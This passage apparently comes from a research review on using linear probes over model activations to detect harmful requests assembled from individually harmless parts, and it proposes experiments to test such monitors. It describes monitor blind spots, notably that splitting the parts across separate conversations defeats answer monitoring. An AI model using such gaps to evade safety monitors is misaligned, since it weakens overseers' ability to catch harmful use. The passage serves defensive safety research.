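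None of these figures is specifically for harmful requests made of harmless parts. Monitoring the model's answer should in principle help with such requests, but the monitor may detect the harm only after the model has started giving a harmful answer, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifier did. Monitoring the answer also can't help if the parts appear in separate conversations, because no activation then contains the combination.

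### The missing experiments on text

The clearest evidence that a probe can detect a combination comes from tool descriptions, and the four-cell results come from images with text. No experiment described here tests linear probes on text-only requests whose parts are all demonstrably harmless. The closest text result is discouraging, because removing or swapping the rule did not change the accuracy of Sadhu and colleagues' compliance probe.

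Several experiments would help to settle the question:

1. *Crossed parts.* Every part would appear equally often in harmful and harmless requests, as in the four dinners. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would show that the activation contains more than a sum of the parts. Researchers should run the test at every layer and also on the words alone.
2. *New combinations.* The test would use parts that the probe has seen, in pairings that it hasn't. This would show whether the probe reads a general sign of danger or has learned a list of pairings.
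3. *More parts.* With the threshold fixed in advance, accuracy on near misses should fall as k grows if the probe is only counting parts. It could stay level if the model represents the whole combination.
4. *Ordinary and specially trained models.* Comparing a model before and after it learns to refuse such requests would show whether the training created the signal.
5. *Different probes on the same requests.* Researchers could compare linear and polynomial probes, first on the request alone and then on the request with the answer.

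*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazards on construction sites, trains separate probes for the presence of a worker, the presence of an excavator and the dangerous relation between them. It tests the relation probe on matched pairs of images and keeps both images of each tested pair out of training, so the probe can't succeed by recognising the scene. Both methods would transfer well to text, where separate probes could show whether a failed probe has missed one of the parts or only the relation between them.

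*SEAM* adds a control that states the harm in one sentence and leaves every page unchanged. If a probe misses the harm in the original but detects it in this version, it can evidently detect the harm once someone has put the parts together. It would still be unclear whether the model failed to connect the parts or connected them somewhere that the probe couldn't read.
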